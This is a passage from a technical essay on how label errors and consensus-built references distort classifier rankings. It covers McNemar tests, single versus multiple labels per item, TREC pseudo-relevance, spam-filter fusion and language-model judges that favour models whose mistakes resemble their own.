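Suppose 20% of items are positive, and the reference labels have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.98. A majority vote of three independent annotators would give roughly these values if each annotator found 57% of the positives and raised false alarms on 8% of the negatives. System A's sensitivity is 0.20 higher than B's, and its specificity is 0.03 lower. On 10,000 items, A finds 400 more positives and raises 240 more false alarms, so its true lead in accuracy is 160 items, or 1.6 percentage points.

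The reference labels only 240 of those 400 extra positives as positive, and labels the other 160 as negative. A's net gain from them is therefore 80 items instead of 400. The reference correctly labels nearly all of the 240 extra false alarms as negative, so they cost A about 230 items. A appears to be behind by 150 items, or 1.5 points. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of positives and the subscript $R$ marks the reference,

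$$\text{apparent lead of A}=\pi\,(2\,\text{sens}_R-1)\,\Delta_{\text{sens}}+(1-\pi)(2\,\text{spec}_R-1)\,\Delta_{\text{spec}}$$

where each $\Delta$ is A's value minus B's. Here that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.20 − 0.8 × 0.96 × 0.03, or −0.015. Haddad suggests in a footnote that the results carry over almost unchanged when the two classes have different error rates. For accuracy, as this example shows, they do not.

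If the reference misses more than half of the positives, $2\,\text{sens}_R-1$ is negative, and a system that finds more positives without raising more false alarms gets a lower score. This could happen in practice, since majority vote missed more than half of the cancerous cells in the experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that, on a two-class task, no classifier has a higher expected score than a perfect one if the reference is right more often than wrong on each class and its errors are otherwise random. They conclude that a validation set with wrong labels is reliable for choosing between models.

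That conclusion is too strong for models that are far from perfect. In the example, a perfect system would score 90.4%. A system that scores 89.4% could have a true error of 5% if all its mistakes are missed positives, or 1% if they are all false alarms. By the theorem, the best possible system ranks first, but most comparisons are between two imperfect systems.

Changing the measure can help. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues showed in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) that balanced error and AUC are immune to errors of this type. Balanced accuracy, which is 1 minus balanced error, is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Let $w$ be the share of the reference's positive labels that are correct, and $v$ the share of its negative labels that are correct. Adding the formulas for apparent recall and apparent specificity from the previous section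 gives

$$\text{apparent lead in balanced accuracy}=(w+v-1)\times\text{true lead in balanced accuracy}$$

Both systems have the same $w$ and $v$, so their ranking survives whenever $w + v > 1$. In the example, $w$ is 0.88 and $v$ is 0.91, and A's measured lead in balanced accuracy is 6.7 points, compared with a true lead of 8.5.

However, balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight, even if one is rare, so a system can be ahead on balanced accuracy and behind on accuracy when the labels are perfect. Switching measures may therefore give the right ranking on balanced accuracy when the evaluator needed the ranking on accuracy. The immunity also disappears if some items in a class are more likely to get a wrong label than others. In one of the counterexamples in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016), annotators mislabel some of the negatives, but only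 among items that are at most 50% likely to be positive. If they mislabel half of those negatives, an item with a 40% chance of being positive gets a positive label 70% of the time, while an item with a 60% chance gets one 60% of the time. AUC measured against these labels would favor a system that wrongly ranks the first item above the second.

### A significant result in the wrong direction

Researchers often use a significance test to check one classifier's lead over another. When both are scored on the same items, a common choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the items where exactly one classifier matches the reference. If the two were equally good at matching the reference, we would expect each to match it on about half of these items.

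In the first reversal, B matches the reference on 755 of the 1,300 disputed items and A matches it on 545. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. The test correctly shows that B matches the reference more often, but it doesn't measure whether the reference is right. A reader who takes the result as evidence that B is more accurate will be confident in the wrong ranking.

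A larger test set makes the reversal more likely. With 100 items, sampling noise still puts A, the better classifier, ahead about a quarter of the time. This falls to about 3% with 1,000 items, and with 10,000 it almost never happens. Dorner and Hardt point out that when the better classifier's expected apparent lead is negative, the probability of picking it goes to zero as the test set grows.

### One label per item or several

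The formula also helps in deciding how to spend a labelling budget. Benchmark builders usually collect several labels per item and combine them. Dorner and Hardt (2024, revised April 2026) prove that this is usually wasteful for finding the better of two classifiers. With a large enough budget, it is better to label more items once each than to take majority votes on fewer items.

Suppose the budget covers 3,000 labels, each with an 80% chance of being correct. One classifier is right on 82% of items and the other on 80%, and all errors are independent.

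| Labels per item | Items | Wrong reference labels | Expected apparent lead | Chance that the better system scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 20% | 1.2 points | 88% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10.4% | 1.6 points | 81% |
| 5 | 600 | 5.8% | 1.8 points | 77% |

Voting makes the labels much more accurate and brings the apparent lead closer to the true 2 points. But it also leaves fewer items, so the lead varies more by chance.

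A rough calculation shows why, for a fixed total number of labels, having fewer items hurts more than voting helps. The chance of ranking two classifiers correctly depends on the better one's expected lead multiplied by the square root of the number of items. If each label is correct with probability $q$, a majority vote of three increases the expected lead by a factor of $1+2q(1-q)$, which is never more than 1.5. Collecting three labels per item leaves a third as many items, which divides the square root by about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt show that the gain from voting is also smaller than the loss from having fewer items for any larger number of labels per item.

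This calculation isn't a proof, because it compares bounds on the probability of failure, and one bound might be looser than the other. The proof uses Cramér's theorem, a result about how quickly rare events become rarer as a sample grows. Let $x$ be the probability that an item counts in favour of the better system, $y$ the probability that it counts in favour of the worse one, and $z$ the probability that the two systems agree. With $n$ items, the probability that the better system fails to come out ahead is at most

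$$\left(2\sqrt{xy}+z\right)^n$$

and for large $n$ it falls at this exponential rate. Dorner and Hardt prove that, for the same number of labels, it falls faster with single labels than with votes.

The bound also gives a better estimate of how many systems a benchmark can compare. In one example, 1,500 items have one label each, the labels are 75% accurate, and the best system is 85% accurate while its rivals are 75% accurate. The bound guarantees a 95% chance of finding the best of more than 17 systems, while Hoeffding's inequality, an older and more common bound, can't guarantee that for even two.

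The theorem applies only to large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt conjecture that collecting one label per item is also best for small budgets. They checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracies, test set sizes and labels per item. When the theorem's assumptions held, one label per item never did worse than several, apart from tiny differences that they attribute to rounding.

### Where the single-label rule fails

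The most important assumption is that the reference is at least as accurate on items that only the better system gets right as on items that only the worse system gets right. The first reversal breaks this assumption because the reference is 65% accurate on items that only A gets right and 95% accurate on items that only B gets right. Voting over several labels per item can then restore the correct order, whereas labeling more items once each would only increase confidence in the wrong one. If each annotator independently has a 65% chance of being right about every item that only A gets right and a 95% chance for every item that only B gets right, voting with three, five and seven labels per item reduces B's false lead from 2.1 points to 1.4, 0.8 and 0.2. With nine labels, A leads by about 0.3 points.

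Voting helps here only because most annotators are right about each item. If nearly everyone were instead right about the same 65% of the items and wrong about the rest, a vote of nine would be no better than a single label. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that a randomly chosen annotator is more likely to be right than wrong about each item. Under that assumption, the correct label is the one most of the crowd would choose, so "better" means better at matching the crowd's majority answer.

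Differences in difficulty also matter, because voting corrects few mistakes on items where annotators are close to guessing. The theorem assumes that such items are not concentrated among those that only the worse system gets right. If they were, voting would correct fewer of the wrong labels that count against the worse system, which would help the better system. These assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. Single labels still did better in about two thirds of the checked combinations where the reference was less accurate on the better system's items.

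The rule also assumes that unlabelled items are free, which is reasonable for web pages but not for biopsies. If an item costs as much as two labels, an item with one label costs three units and an item with three labels costs five, so using votes of three reduces the number of items by a factor of only 1.67. With 80% accurate labels, the vote increases the expected lead by a factor of 1.32. This is more than the square root of 1.67, which is 1.29, so voting is slightly better.

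Dorner and Hardt make a further exception for anyone who needs to know a system's accuracy as well as its rank. In the table above, single labels give the best chance of the right order, but they would make a system that is right 82% of the time appear to be right only 69% of the time. Dorner and Hardt also recommend first collecting several labels for a small sample to find out whether annotators understand the task.

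The theorem covers only two-class tasks and majority votes, so it doesn't show that single labels beat Dawid-Skene. Dawid-Skene needs several labels per item. With only one, annotators never agree or disagree, so a spammer can't be identified from the labels alone.

Evaluators may also need many labels per item when the disagreement itself matters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters a reliable comparison requires. The same person rates many items and may be consistently harsh or lenient, which ordinary tests often don't account for. Accounting for it raised the p-values and the budget required. For comparisons based on mean absolute error, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety, and from 9 to 20 on a set of toxicity ratings. These results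 limit how widely the single-label rule applies, but they don't contradict the theorem, which is about accuracy on items with a single right answer.

### How much rankings change in practice

Reversals seem to be uncommon when the same wrong labels affect all systems in much the same way. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark that tests language models on the running time and memory use of code, simulated this for the tasks in which models predict these properties. It corrupted 15% of the labels, matching the error rate found by comparing the labels with human ones. The scores of all the models shrank by nearly the same proportion. At most three of the 45 or 66 pairs of models changed places in each test, except in memory prediction under an error pattern called "optimistic", where nine of 66 did. The pairs that changed places generally had close scores to begin with.

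Despite its title, the best-known study of real label errors, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), also found that correcting the labels left the ranking of classifiers largely unchanged. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, and five crowd workers reviewed each one, or a sample of them in the largest sets. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. In the ImageNet validation set, the workers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels and agreed on a replacement for 1,428 of them. The study scored 34 image classifiers with the original labels and again with the corrected ones.

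The ranking changed dramatically on the 1,428 relabelled images alone. The table gives the rank of four of the classifiers on just those images.

| Classifier | Rank with original labels | Rank with corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-large | 1 | 29 |
| Xception | 2 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 2 |
| ResNet-18 | 34 | 1 |

Large models such as NASNet matched the wrong labels more often than small ones such as ResNet-18. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn a data set's systematic mistakes better, or that researchers had tuned the newer models to score well on these labels. In the gap formula, this means the reference is less accurate on items that only the small model gets right.

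Part of the change in ranking probably comes from how the images were chosen. The algorithm flagged images using ResNet-50's predictions, and the corrected label was the one the algorithm had suggested. This gives ResNet-50, and perhaps the smaller ResNet-18, an advantage on these images.

After images with no agreed label were removed, the relabelled images made up only 2.9% of the test set, too few to change the overall ranking. To find the share at which it would change, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled images at random. ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels when relabelled images reached 9% of the test set. At that point the two models have equal overall accuracy, so ResNet-18's lead on the relabelled images must be about ten times ResNet-50's lead on the other 91%. Test sets with that many wrong labels are common outside well-kept benchmarks, but their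 mistakes would differ and might not favour the same models.

The ImageNet ranking was stable after correction, but this covered only the mistakes that the algorithm found and the crowd workers could agree to correct. The ranking might still change if every label were corrected. When experts reviewed a sample of images that the algorithm had not flagged, they found a problem with 16% of the labels, often because a second object in the picture could equally well have been the label. This suggests that close to 20% of the validation labels have some problem.

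Urkullu, Pérez and Calvo studied the choice of reference in *On the Evaluation and Selection of Classifier Learning Algorithms with Crowdsourced Data*. They simulated 1,000 items, annotators of varying skill and 100 classifiers, each slightly worse than the one before. They ranked the classifiers by AUC in three ways: using majority-vote labels, scoring against each annotator's labels separately and averaging the results, and keeping the share of positive votes for each item as a probability. For each ranking, they measured the share of classifier pairs in the wrong order, which is 50% for a random ranking.

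Keeping the vote shares gave the best rankings on average, and majority vote gave the worst. As a benchmark, Urkullu and colleagues ranked the classifiers using one error-free label per item, drawn at random from the item's true probabilities. This benchmark put about 9% of classifier pairs in the wrong order. With annotators who were right 80% of the time on average, vote shares beat the benchmark with five or more labels per item, while majority vote needed 45. With 90% accurate annotators, majority vote still needed 27. When annotators were barely better than chance, every method put at least a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

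The simulation favoured vote shares because each item's probability of being positive could be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a hard label discards that information. The annotators' mistakes were also unrelated to the classifiers', so the misordered pairs come from lost detail and random noise and don't include the reversals that shared mistakes can cause.

Wrong labels can also change a ranking before the final test, when researchers use them to choose each system's settings. Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025), in *crowd-hpo*, compared 13 methods for training classifiers on crowd labels. They used 35 versions of five data sets, in which majority vote mislabelled between 11% and 87% of the training items. For each method they tried 50 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and picked the best one by various criteria, some based on true labels, some on majority or weighted votes,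 and some on the individual crowd labels. All final scores came from a test set with clean labels.

The ranking of the 13 methods depended on the criterion used to choose their settings. On a set of news articles, one method came first with its default settings but only fifth after tuning with true labels, while another rose from ninth to first. Tuning with crowd labels worked nearly as well as tuning with true labels, especially when Herde and colleagues averaged the rankings from several criteria. Tuning with majority votes worked less well, but still better than the default settings. Under every criterion, training on majority-vote labels came last and the same three methods ranked near the top.

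## Grading systems against a consensus they helped to make

When outside labels are too expensive, evaluators sometimes build the reference from the outputs of the classifiers under test, unlike in most of the comparisons so far. Each classifier then gets credit for agreeing with a consensus that includes its own vote.

Suppose three systems are each right 80% of the time on a two-class task and err independently. Their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. A system disagrees with the vote only when the other two contradict it. On 3.2% of items it is right and they are both wrong (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2), and on 12.8% it is wrong and they are both right (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8). Each system therefore disagrees with the consensus on 16% of items and scores 84% against it.

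An equally accurate fourth system that took no part in the vote scores much lower. If its errors are also independent, it matches the consensus on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104, or 73.8%, of items. A system outside the vote would have to be right about 93% of the time to score 84%, and even a perfect one would score only 89.6%.

The gap comes from shared mistakes. A majority of three can be wrong only if at least two of the voters are, so each voter repeats 69% of the reference's mistakes, while the outsider repeats 20% by chance. The voters' advantage shrinks as more independent systems join, because each vote matters less:

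| Number of voters, each 80% accurate | Accuracy of the majority vote | Each voter's score | Equally good outsider's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.0% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 81.4% | 76.5% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 80.3% | 78.8% |

A large panel offers less protection if its members make the same mistakes. The nine language-model judges that Kohli tested were worth only about two independent votes.

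### Fitted accuracies and consensus scores

A voter's estimated accuracy in a fitted Dawid-Skene model is easy to confuse with its score against the model's consensus labels. In the three-system example, each pair agrees on 68% of items, and with enough items the model recovers each system's correct accuracy of 80% from those agreement rates. But the model's consensus labels are the same as the majority vote, so each system still scores 84% against them.

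The extra four points come from turning probabilities into hard labels. All three systems agree on 52% of items, and their shared answer is right 98.5% of the time. They split two to one on the other 48%, where the majority answer is right only 80% of the time. A voter is on the winning side of two thirds of the splits. If a match with the majority on a split item earns 0.8 of a point and a match with the minority earns 0.2, the voter's score is

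$$0.52\times0.985+0.48\left(\tfrac23\times0.8+\tfrac13\times0.2\right)=0.80$$

Scoring against the probabilities lowers the outsider's score to 69.8%, because it gets only partial credit on every split item, even when it is right. A fair comparison would add the outsider to the model as a fourth annotator. If its errors are independent of the others', its fitted accuracy will also be 80%.

The two figures can differ more when the systems are not equally accurate. With accuracies of 95%, 65% and 65%, as in the earlier weighted-vote example, the consensus labels are the best system's own answers. That system scores 100% against them, although the fitted model estimates its accuracy at 95%. The other two systems each score 63.5%.

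Grading systems by their fitted accuracies removes the advantage of having a vote in the consensus, but systems that share mistakes still score too high. In the earlier example, two annotators who trained together and an independent third were each right 80% of the time, yet the model estimated 91% accuracy for the pair and 72% for the third.

### Leaving a system out of its own reference

The usual fix is to score each system against a consensus of the others, as Smyth and colleagues did with the geologists who marked volcanoes on Venus. If four independent systems are each 80% accurate, each scores 73.8% against the majority vote of the other three. These scores are still too low because the majority vote is sometimes wrong, but equally good systems get equal scores.

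Each system is now graded against a different reference, and the best system gets the least accurate one, because only that reference leaves out the best system's votes. Suppose one system is 90% accurate and three are 70% accurate. The best system's reference is right 78.4% of the time, and the others' references are right 86.8% of the time. The best system scores 72.7% and the others 64.7%, so a true lead of 20 points appears as 8. If all four were graded against the best system's reference, with independent errors, the lead would be 11.4 points.

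Leaving out a system's own vote also leaves the votes of similar systems in the reference. Suppose A and B are two versions of the same model and always give the same answer, while C and D err independently. All four are right 80% of the time. A's reference is the majority of B, C and D. B votes exactly as A would have, so A scores 84%. C's reference is the majority of A, B and D, which A and B always decide, so C scores 68%, its rate of agreement with A. This 16-point gap is larger than the one between voters and outsiders in the first example.

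Leaving out all of a system's close relatives would fix this case, if evaluators know which systems are related. Researchers who compare search engines have run into the same problem. Sakai and Lin (2010), in *Ranking Retrieval Systems without Relevance Assessments*, describe a method by Anselm Spoerri that scores systems partly on how many documents only they return. Spoerri allowed just one entry per team, because two similar entries would return the same documents, which would then not count as unique to either.

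### Ten classifiers and no expert labels

*Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (Jung and Lease, 2012) tested how well such schemes reproduce a ranking based on expert labels. Ten teams at the TREC conference each submitted a classifier that judged whether documents were relevant to a search. The classifiers combined crowd workers' judgments, so they probably shared some mistakes. Each classifier labelled 16,758 examples, and experts at NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, labelled a test set of 1,000.

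Jung and Lease compared two ways to score the ten classifiers. In "combine and score", they merged the classifiers' answers into one set of pseudo-gold labels, by majority vote or by Dawid-Skene fitted with EM, and scored every classifier against it. In "score and combine", they scored the classifiers against many different label sets and averaged the results. In one version, they used each classifier's labels in turn to score the other nine. In another, called sampling, they built 1,000 label sets by picking a classifier at random to label each item.

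When each item's reference label comes from a classifier chosen at random, a classifier is graded partly against its own labels, but this does not distort a ranking by accuracy. With ten classifiers, each supplies the reference label for a tenth of the items on average and always matches it on those items. On average, every classifier therefore scores the same ten percentage points, plus nine tenths of its average agreement with the others. A majority vote or a fitted consensus may distort the ranking, because some classifiers influence it more than others.

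Jung and Lease also scored the classifiers directly against separately collected crowd labels and used the same labels to train a naive Bayes model. This model is similar to Dawid-Skene but learns the classifiers' error rates from the crowd labels. The table gives Kendall's tau between each method's ranking and the experts'. Tau is 1 if two rankings are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

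| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene (EM) | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Sampling | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Naive Bayes trained on crowd labels | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Crowd labels used directly | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

Outside labels helped most with precision and specificity. For accuracy, the advantage over EM was statistically significant by Jung and Lease's test but small in practice. EM put 7 of the 45 pairs of classifiers in the wrong order, while sampling and direct crowd scoring each put 6. On a separate validation set, majority vote was the worst of ten methods at ranking by accuracy.

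The estimated scores correlated much better with the experts' scores than the rankings did. For EM the correlation was 0.91 on accuracy, 0.98 on precision and 0.99 on recall, but only 0.54 on specificity. One very bad classifier probably explains much of this. It was right on 37% of the test items, while the other nine were right on 53% to 70%, and it agreed with almost none of the others. EM correctly ranked it last on accuracy, precision and recall, and a single extreme point can raise a correlation a lot. But its specificity was 0.60, tied with four others for second place. EM ranked one of the top three classifiers on specificity last, probably this one.

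EM also misranked some of the better classifiers. Five classifiers tied for first on accuracy, and EM ranked one of them sixth. It ranked the most precise classifier fourth or fifth (Jung and Lease give both figures), though it ranked the top three on recall correctly. The consensus was too weak to separate the leaders reliably. EM's pseudo-gold labels matched the experts' labels on 69.2% of items, while the best single classifier matched them on 70%.

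Jung and Lease conclude that evaluation without expert labels is "a fairly effective approximation". That seems fair for finding a very bad system, but the ranking was much less useful for choosing among the best five. We also can't tell from one set of ten classifiers how often the method would fail elsewhere.

### Seventeen spam filters

Cormack and Kołcz had a stronger reason to use pseudo-gold, because their best spam filter seemed more accurate than the human labels. They took the scores that 17 filters gave the 80,476 emails described earlier, converted each filter's scores to estimated log-odds of spam, and combined the log-odds by logistic regression. This method differs from Dawid-Skene, but it also produces a reference from the systems under test.

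One filter, a support vector machine adjusted to tolerate mislabelled training messages, rose from ninth place to first on ROC area when the pseudo-gold labels replaced the TREC organisers' labels. Cormack and Kołcz reported that its area above the curve fell from 0.30% to 0.041%. This area is the probability that a random legitimate message gets a higher spam score than a random spam message.

The filter's ninth place was probably the misleading result, because it had the lowest error rate by both the organisers' and the volunteers' labels. Mistakes in the reference can also greatly reduce a good filter's ROC area. If the reference lists a spam message as legitimate and the filter correctly gives it a very high spam score, the message counts as wrongly ranked above nearly every message labelled spam. A filter that gave it a lower score would rank it above fewer of those messages and so lose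 less ROC area.

Cormack and Kołcz checked the fused labels the same way they had checked the organisers' labels, using a third set of labels to settle disagreements. When they used one set of volunteer labels for this, there was no significant difference between the fused labels and the best filter. When they used the organisers' labels, the fused labels did clearly better than the best filter. The fused labels therefore seem at least as good as the best filter, and so better than the organisers' labels, which the best filter had already beaten.

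The best filter's estimated error rate fell from 1.82% with the organisers' labels to 0.85% with the fused labels, and the other filters' rates fell too. Cormack and Kołcz take this as consistent with better labels, but we would also expect the rates to fall if the fused labels repeated mistakes the filters shared. Cormack and Kołcz acknowledge that the labels may partly reflect "group think", since all 17 filters classified messages only by their text. If nearly all of them misclassified a carefully worded scam as legitimate, the fused labels would record it as legitimate and the filters' errors would be counted as correct answers.

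They argue that group think mainly affects the size of the error rates, because their check on disagreements is insensitive to it. That holds when independent people settle the disagreements. A ranking based on the fused labels alone could still favour filters that make the most common mistakes. For example, six of the 17 filters were versions of the same logistic-regression program, so they had a good chance of swaying the consensus.

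Such a bloc can't explain why the winning filter rose, since the only closely related filter was the least accurate of the 17. But logistic regression can give a strong filter a lot of weight, so the fused labels may have reflected the winner's answers, as in the example where the best of three systems scored 100%. Refitting the labels without each filter in turn would have shown how much this mattered.

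The same method cut error rates on a second collection of 198,574 messages, where the rate for one of the best filters fell from 6.0% to 2.6%. But each message had only one human label, from its recipient, so there was no third opinion for checking whether the fused labels were more accurate.

### Excellent search systems that look bad

Grading against a consensus puts systems that are better than the rest in an unusual way at the greatest disadvantage. Research on search engines has documented this since 2001. At TREC, many systems search the same documents for the same topics, and people judge whether the top results are relevant. Ellen Voorhees found in 1998 that replacing one judge with another barely changed the ranking of the systems, even though judges often disagreed.

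In *Ranking Retrieval Systems Without Relevance Judgments* (2001), Soboroff, Nicholas and Cahan pooled the systems' top results, drew documents from the pool at random, and treated those documents as relevant instead of asking human judges. In the version that worked best, a document entered the draw once for each system that had returned it. The resulting rankings correlated with the official ones, but the best systems ranked far too low.

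Aslam and Savell (2003), in *On the effectiveness of evaluating retrieval systems*, explained why. They ranked systems by how much their results overlapped with other systems' results, and got almost the same ranking as the random draw. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, accepts the explanation and calls the 2001 method a "popularity contest". In one year's data, an average of 11 systems had returned each relevant document and only 3 had returned each irrelevant one. Popularity is therefore a useful sign of relevance, which is why the method worked for most systems. But the method can't distinguish a system that finds relevant documents the others miss from one that returns irrelevant documents the others don't.

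A two-class example shows how large the penalty can be. Suppose nine classifiers all get the same 15% of items wrong, and each is right on 95% of the rest, with independent errors. A tenth classifier is right on 95% of all items. The consensus is wrong on that 15% and almost always right elsewhere.

| | True accuracy | Score against the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine similar classifiers | 81% | 96% |
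| The unusual classifier | 95% | 82% |

Leaving the unusual classifier out of its own reference changes almost nothing, because the others outvote it nine to one. Dawid-Skene would make the same mistake and estimate the unusual classifier's accuracy at about 82%. The reference is wrong on most of the items that only this classifier gets right, which is the condition under which the gap formula gives a reversed ranking.

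In *A Case for Automatic System Evaluation*, Hauff, Hiemstra and colleagues (2010) checked how often this happens in sixteen TREC data sets. The random draw from 2001 was the most consistent of the four methods they compared. The table shows where it ranked the system that was actually best in seven of the data sets.

| Data set | Systems | Kendall's tau | Estimated place of the best system | Best system used human help |
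|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8 | 129 | 0.54 | 113 | Yes |
| TREC-10 | 97 | 0.64 | 83 | Yes |
| Terabyte 2004 | 70 | 0.71 | 30 | No |
| Terabyte 2005 | 58 | 0.66 | 32 | No |
| Legal 2007 | 68 | 0.74 | 4 | Yes, but less |
| Genomics 2007 | 66 | 0.56 | 1 | Yes, but less |
| Enterprise discussion 2005 | 57 | 0.67 | 1 | No |

The overall correlation is a poor guide to whether the estimated ranking puts the best system first. The best system was ranked 113th in TREC-8 and first in Genomics 2007, though tau was almost the same for both. Hauff and colleagues attribute most of the variation to human involvement. In the older data sets, people had helped to produce the best results, for example by reordering documents by hand, so those results looked unlike any automatic system's. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the best systems in both Terabyte sets were fully automatic and were still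 ranked near the middle.

Giving unusual systems more influence over the reference may not fix the problem. One method from 2006 built its pseudo-gold labels only from the half of the systems that differed most from the average. In Sakai and Lin's tests, this made the predicted rankings worse. Hauff and colleagues point out that a system unlike the average may be very good or very bad. Without outside labels, there is no way to tell which from the results.

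Sakai and Lin found that counting how many systems returned each document worked as well as any more complicated method. They proposed using these counts to make a rough forecast of teams' scores, which the human judgments would later correct. In one evaluation, teams submitted their results in August 2006 and had to wait until late November for the official scores. A forecast could help teams plan experiments during such a wait.

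### When people judge what the systems find

Ordinary TREC evaluation also depends on the systems under test, but less strongly. The systems determine which documents the judges see, and scoring usually treats unjudged documents as irrelevant. A new system could therefore lose credit for relevant documents that no earlier system had found. Slides from CLEF (2020), a European evaluation forum, distinguish a "fair" collection, which has no bias against the systems that contributed to it, from a "reusable" one, which is also fair to systems that did not contribute.

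The standard check is a version of leave-one-out. *Using supervised machine learning to automatically build relevance judgments* (2017) describes how Justin Zobel removed a system's results from the pool to measure that system's contribution. The judges had seen only 50% to 70% of the relevant documents for some searches, but the rankings were still reliable. The likely reason, according to a NIST summary, is that the missing relevant documents were spread roughly evenly across systems. The summary reports no bias against systems outside the pool.

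That reassurance applies to the older, smaller collections. Soboroff warns in *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments* that in very large collections the judged documents may be too few and may favour some kinds of system over others. Even so, the systems influence only which documents people judge. People still decide whether each document is relevant, so a mistake that all the systems make doesn't automatically become the right answer.

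### Language models that favour similar models

In a 2024 article, Soboroff argues against replacing human judges with a language model. One argument is that no system can score better than the answer key. This is also true of human answer keys, as Soboroff acknowledges, and it needn't distort a ranking of systems that are all worse than the key. The more serious objection is that search systems increasingly contain the same language models that would write the key. If an older model wrote the key, a system built on a newer and better model would lose points wherever it corrected the older model's mistakes. Soboroff makes an exception for a model with information that the tested systems lack, such as human judgments on the same topics.

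Public leaderboards often use a language model to judge other models' answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) lists Arena-Hard-Auto, AlpacaEval 2.0 and AidanBench as examples. These leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking to avoid favouritism. As with A and B in the earlier example, that doesn't help if the ranking includes models that make the same mistakes as the judge.

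Suppose a judge is wrong on 30 of 100 questions and passes only answers that match its own. Two models each answer 60 questions correctly, and the judge passes 50 of each model's correct answers. The first model also repeats the judge's wrong answer on 15 questions, and the second does so on 5. The judge therefore gives the first model 65% and the second 55%.

To measure such overlap, Goel and colleagues compared how often two models choose the same option on multiple-choice questions with how often they would do so by chance, given their accuracies:

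$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities that the models assign to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from independent models. With four options and two models that each give the correct one an average probability of 0.7, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 0.52. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.76, $\kappa$ is 0.5. $\kappa$ is lower for two models that make different mistakes than for two that choose the same wrong option.

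They then had nine judges grade 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. The judge Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version, which has an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

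Part of that correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. Controlling for the models' accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained significant for all nine. The control may be imperfect, because it used multiple-choice accuracy while the judges graded written answers. Goel and colleagues also note that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores. A causal link is plausible, though, because a judge that relies on its own knowledge will tend to accept other models' mistakes when it would make the same ones.

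The problem may grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. Kohli cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that on some benchmarks models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. Newer models have since replaced nearly all of those in both studies, and the overlap in their mistakes may be larger or smaller.

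Evaluators could exclude a model's whole family from the consensus used to grade it, much as Spoerri limited each team to one entry. This would keep near-copies of the model from influencing its grade, but many shared mistakes would remain, since the errors of Kohli's judges were almost as strongly correlated across families as within them.

Benchmarks that take their labels from the models being tested have all of these problems. In the news-story experiment by de-Marcos and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked much lower against the models' vote than against the dataset's own labels, possibly because the other models shared mistakes. Removing Gemini's vote would probably have changed little, because the other ten models agreed on most stories.

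## Ways to score classifiers without treating the consensus as truth

Excluding a system's labels from the reference used to score it removes one source of bias, but the remaining labels can still be wrong. Evaluators can account for those errors if they have more information, such as the reference's error rate or a gold sample. Otherwise, they can still work out which conclusions would hold despite the errors.

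### Correcting for a known error rate

On a two-class task with independent errors, the apparent error is $a=r+(1-2r)s$, where $r$ is the reference's error rate and $s$ the system's. Solving for the true error gives

$$s=\frac{a-r}{1-2r}$$

If 4% of the reference labels are wrong, an apparent error of 17.8% becomes 0.138 / 0.92, or 15%. Dividing by $1-2r$ also enlarges the sampling error. With $n$ items,

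$$\text{Var}(\hat s)=\frac{a(1-a)}{n\,(1-2r)^2}$$

The correction multiplies the standard error by 1.1 when 5% of the labels are wrong, by 1.7 at 20% and by 5 at 40%.

A reference usually has different error rates for the two classes. Rogan and Gladen dealt with this in 1978 for medical tests. If a reference with sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$ labels a share $p$ of some group of items positive, the true share of positives in the group is

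$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

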